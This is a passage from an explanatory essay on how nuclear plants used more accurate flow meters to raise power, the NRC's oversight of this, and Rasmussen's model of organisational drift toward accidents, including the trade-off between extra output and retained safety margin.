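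Plants needed the NRC's permission to raise their licensed power, but not for power recovery. The evidence on whether prior review prevents such mistakes is mixed. The NRC approved a higher limit for the Fort Calhoun plant in January 2004, and it was the manufacturer that then warned the owner about the meter. The trade journal NEI Magazine reports that in May the owner asked to return to its old limit, before it had used the new one.

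### Drifting towards an accident

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a general account of why margins shrink in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving inside three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first, staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers push work away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do things. People constantly try small variations, and the two pressures favour those that save money or effort. Work therefore tends to move towards the third boundary over time, even though nobody has decided to make it less safe.

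Rasmussen thought several layers of protection could make this worse. If one layer stops working, the others still prevent an accident, so nobody sees any effect. His examples included the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where a pesticide plant released a cloud of poisonous gas. Before the leak, managers had switched off the refrigeration that kept the stored chemical cold, and a flare meant to burn off escaping gas was out of service.

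The reactors fit parts of this account. Byron may have run above its limit for three years partly because other safety assumptions made the excess harmless. The NRC relied on those assumptions when it allowed owners to reduce the 2%. That was reasonable for one small allowance, but an owner could make the same argument for reducing each of the others in turn, citing those that remain.

The NRC did resist one step in that direction, refusing to let owners adjust the calculation piece by piece. The trade association had suggested that a plant whose measurement error exceeded 2% could offset it with the caution built into other parts of the calculation. Owners would instead have to reduce power, correct the problem, or redo the whole analysis with realistic assumptions and a full account of the uncertainties.

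Other evidence also counts against a general drift. Exelon cut its reactors' power when it found the error, and Fort Calhoun gave up extra output that it already had permission to produce. Raising a reactor's licensed power is also an open decision with a written analysis, unlike a habit that slips a little every month. And accounts of drift mostly start from an accident and work backwards. Investigators who know that an accident followed can find a series of small concessions in almost any organisation, but nobody investigates the plants that made similar concessions and then stopped or reversed them. To test the model properly, researchers would have to follow many plants over time and record their margins before any accident.

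In process plants, operators who want less work can even keep the process further from its limits, as when they clamp the controls to have a quieter shift. This reduces output, but it also counters the pressure to cut costs. An automatic controller can run near a limit without tiring. If it replaces the operators' judgement, the pressure to cut costs remains, with one less force opposing it. A plant run by AI could therefore drift further toward its limits than one run by people, unless something else replaces the operators' reluctance.

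Rasmussen expected excessive margins to erode under pressure in unpredictable ways, and thought it might be safer to work close to a boundary that everyone could see. That supports recalculation, provided the boundary is where people think it is. At Byron, the operators' instruments showed the boundary in the wrong place.

### Output or safety

At the reactors with the troubled meter, the slack went to output. Of the 30 that the NRC counted in 2004, 17 used it to recover lost power and 13 to raise their licensed power. This doesn't show that owners always choose output over safety, because a company that didn't want more output had little reason to buy the meter. But it does show that owners usually commit the slack before they install the better instrument, because they buy it expecting to sell more electricity.

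Despite the problems with the earlier meter, Byron and Braidwood later applied to raise their power by about 1.6% using the competitor's meters, and NS Energy reports that the NRC agreed. The NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates* lists 32 requests to raise reactors' power between 2026 and 2032, ten of which rely on smaller measurement errors. Software may eventually do some of what new meters do. In August 2023, the NRC issued its *Final Safety Evaluation Associated for EPRI Technical Report 3002018337*, which concerns a method that reduces the uncertainty in a plant's power by comparing many of its existing measurements.

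Extra output can benefit the public. For example, more electricity from an existing reactor can replace electricity from coal, which harms people's health. An owner who used none of the slack would also have less reason to pay for better control, and without better control nobody would get the added safety. But the owner's income is a poor guide to how much slack to use, because it leaves out the risk to the neighbours.

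A company could use part of the slack and keep the rest in case the new equipment is less accurate than it seems. Suppose the thermometer in the chemical unit reads 5 degrees too low, so the unit runs 5 degrees hotter than its target on average. If the company has used all the slack and set the target to 390 °C, the temperature will exceed 400 °C about 12% of the time. With a target of 385 °C, it will exceed 400 °C 1% of the time, the risk the company originally accepted. The company would still get half the extra output.
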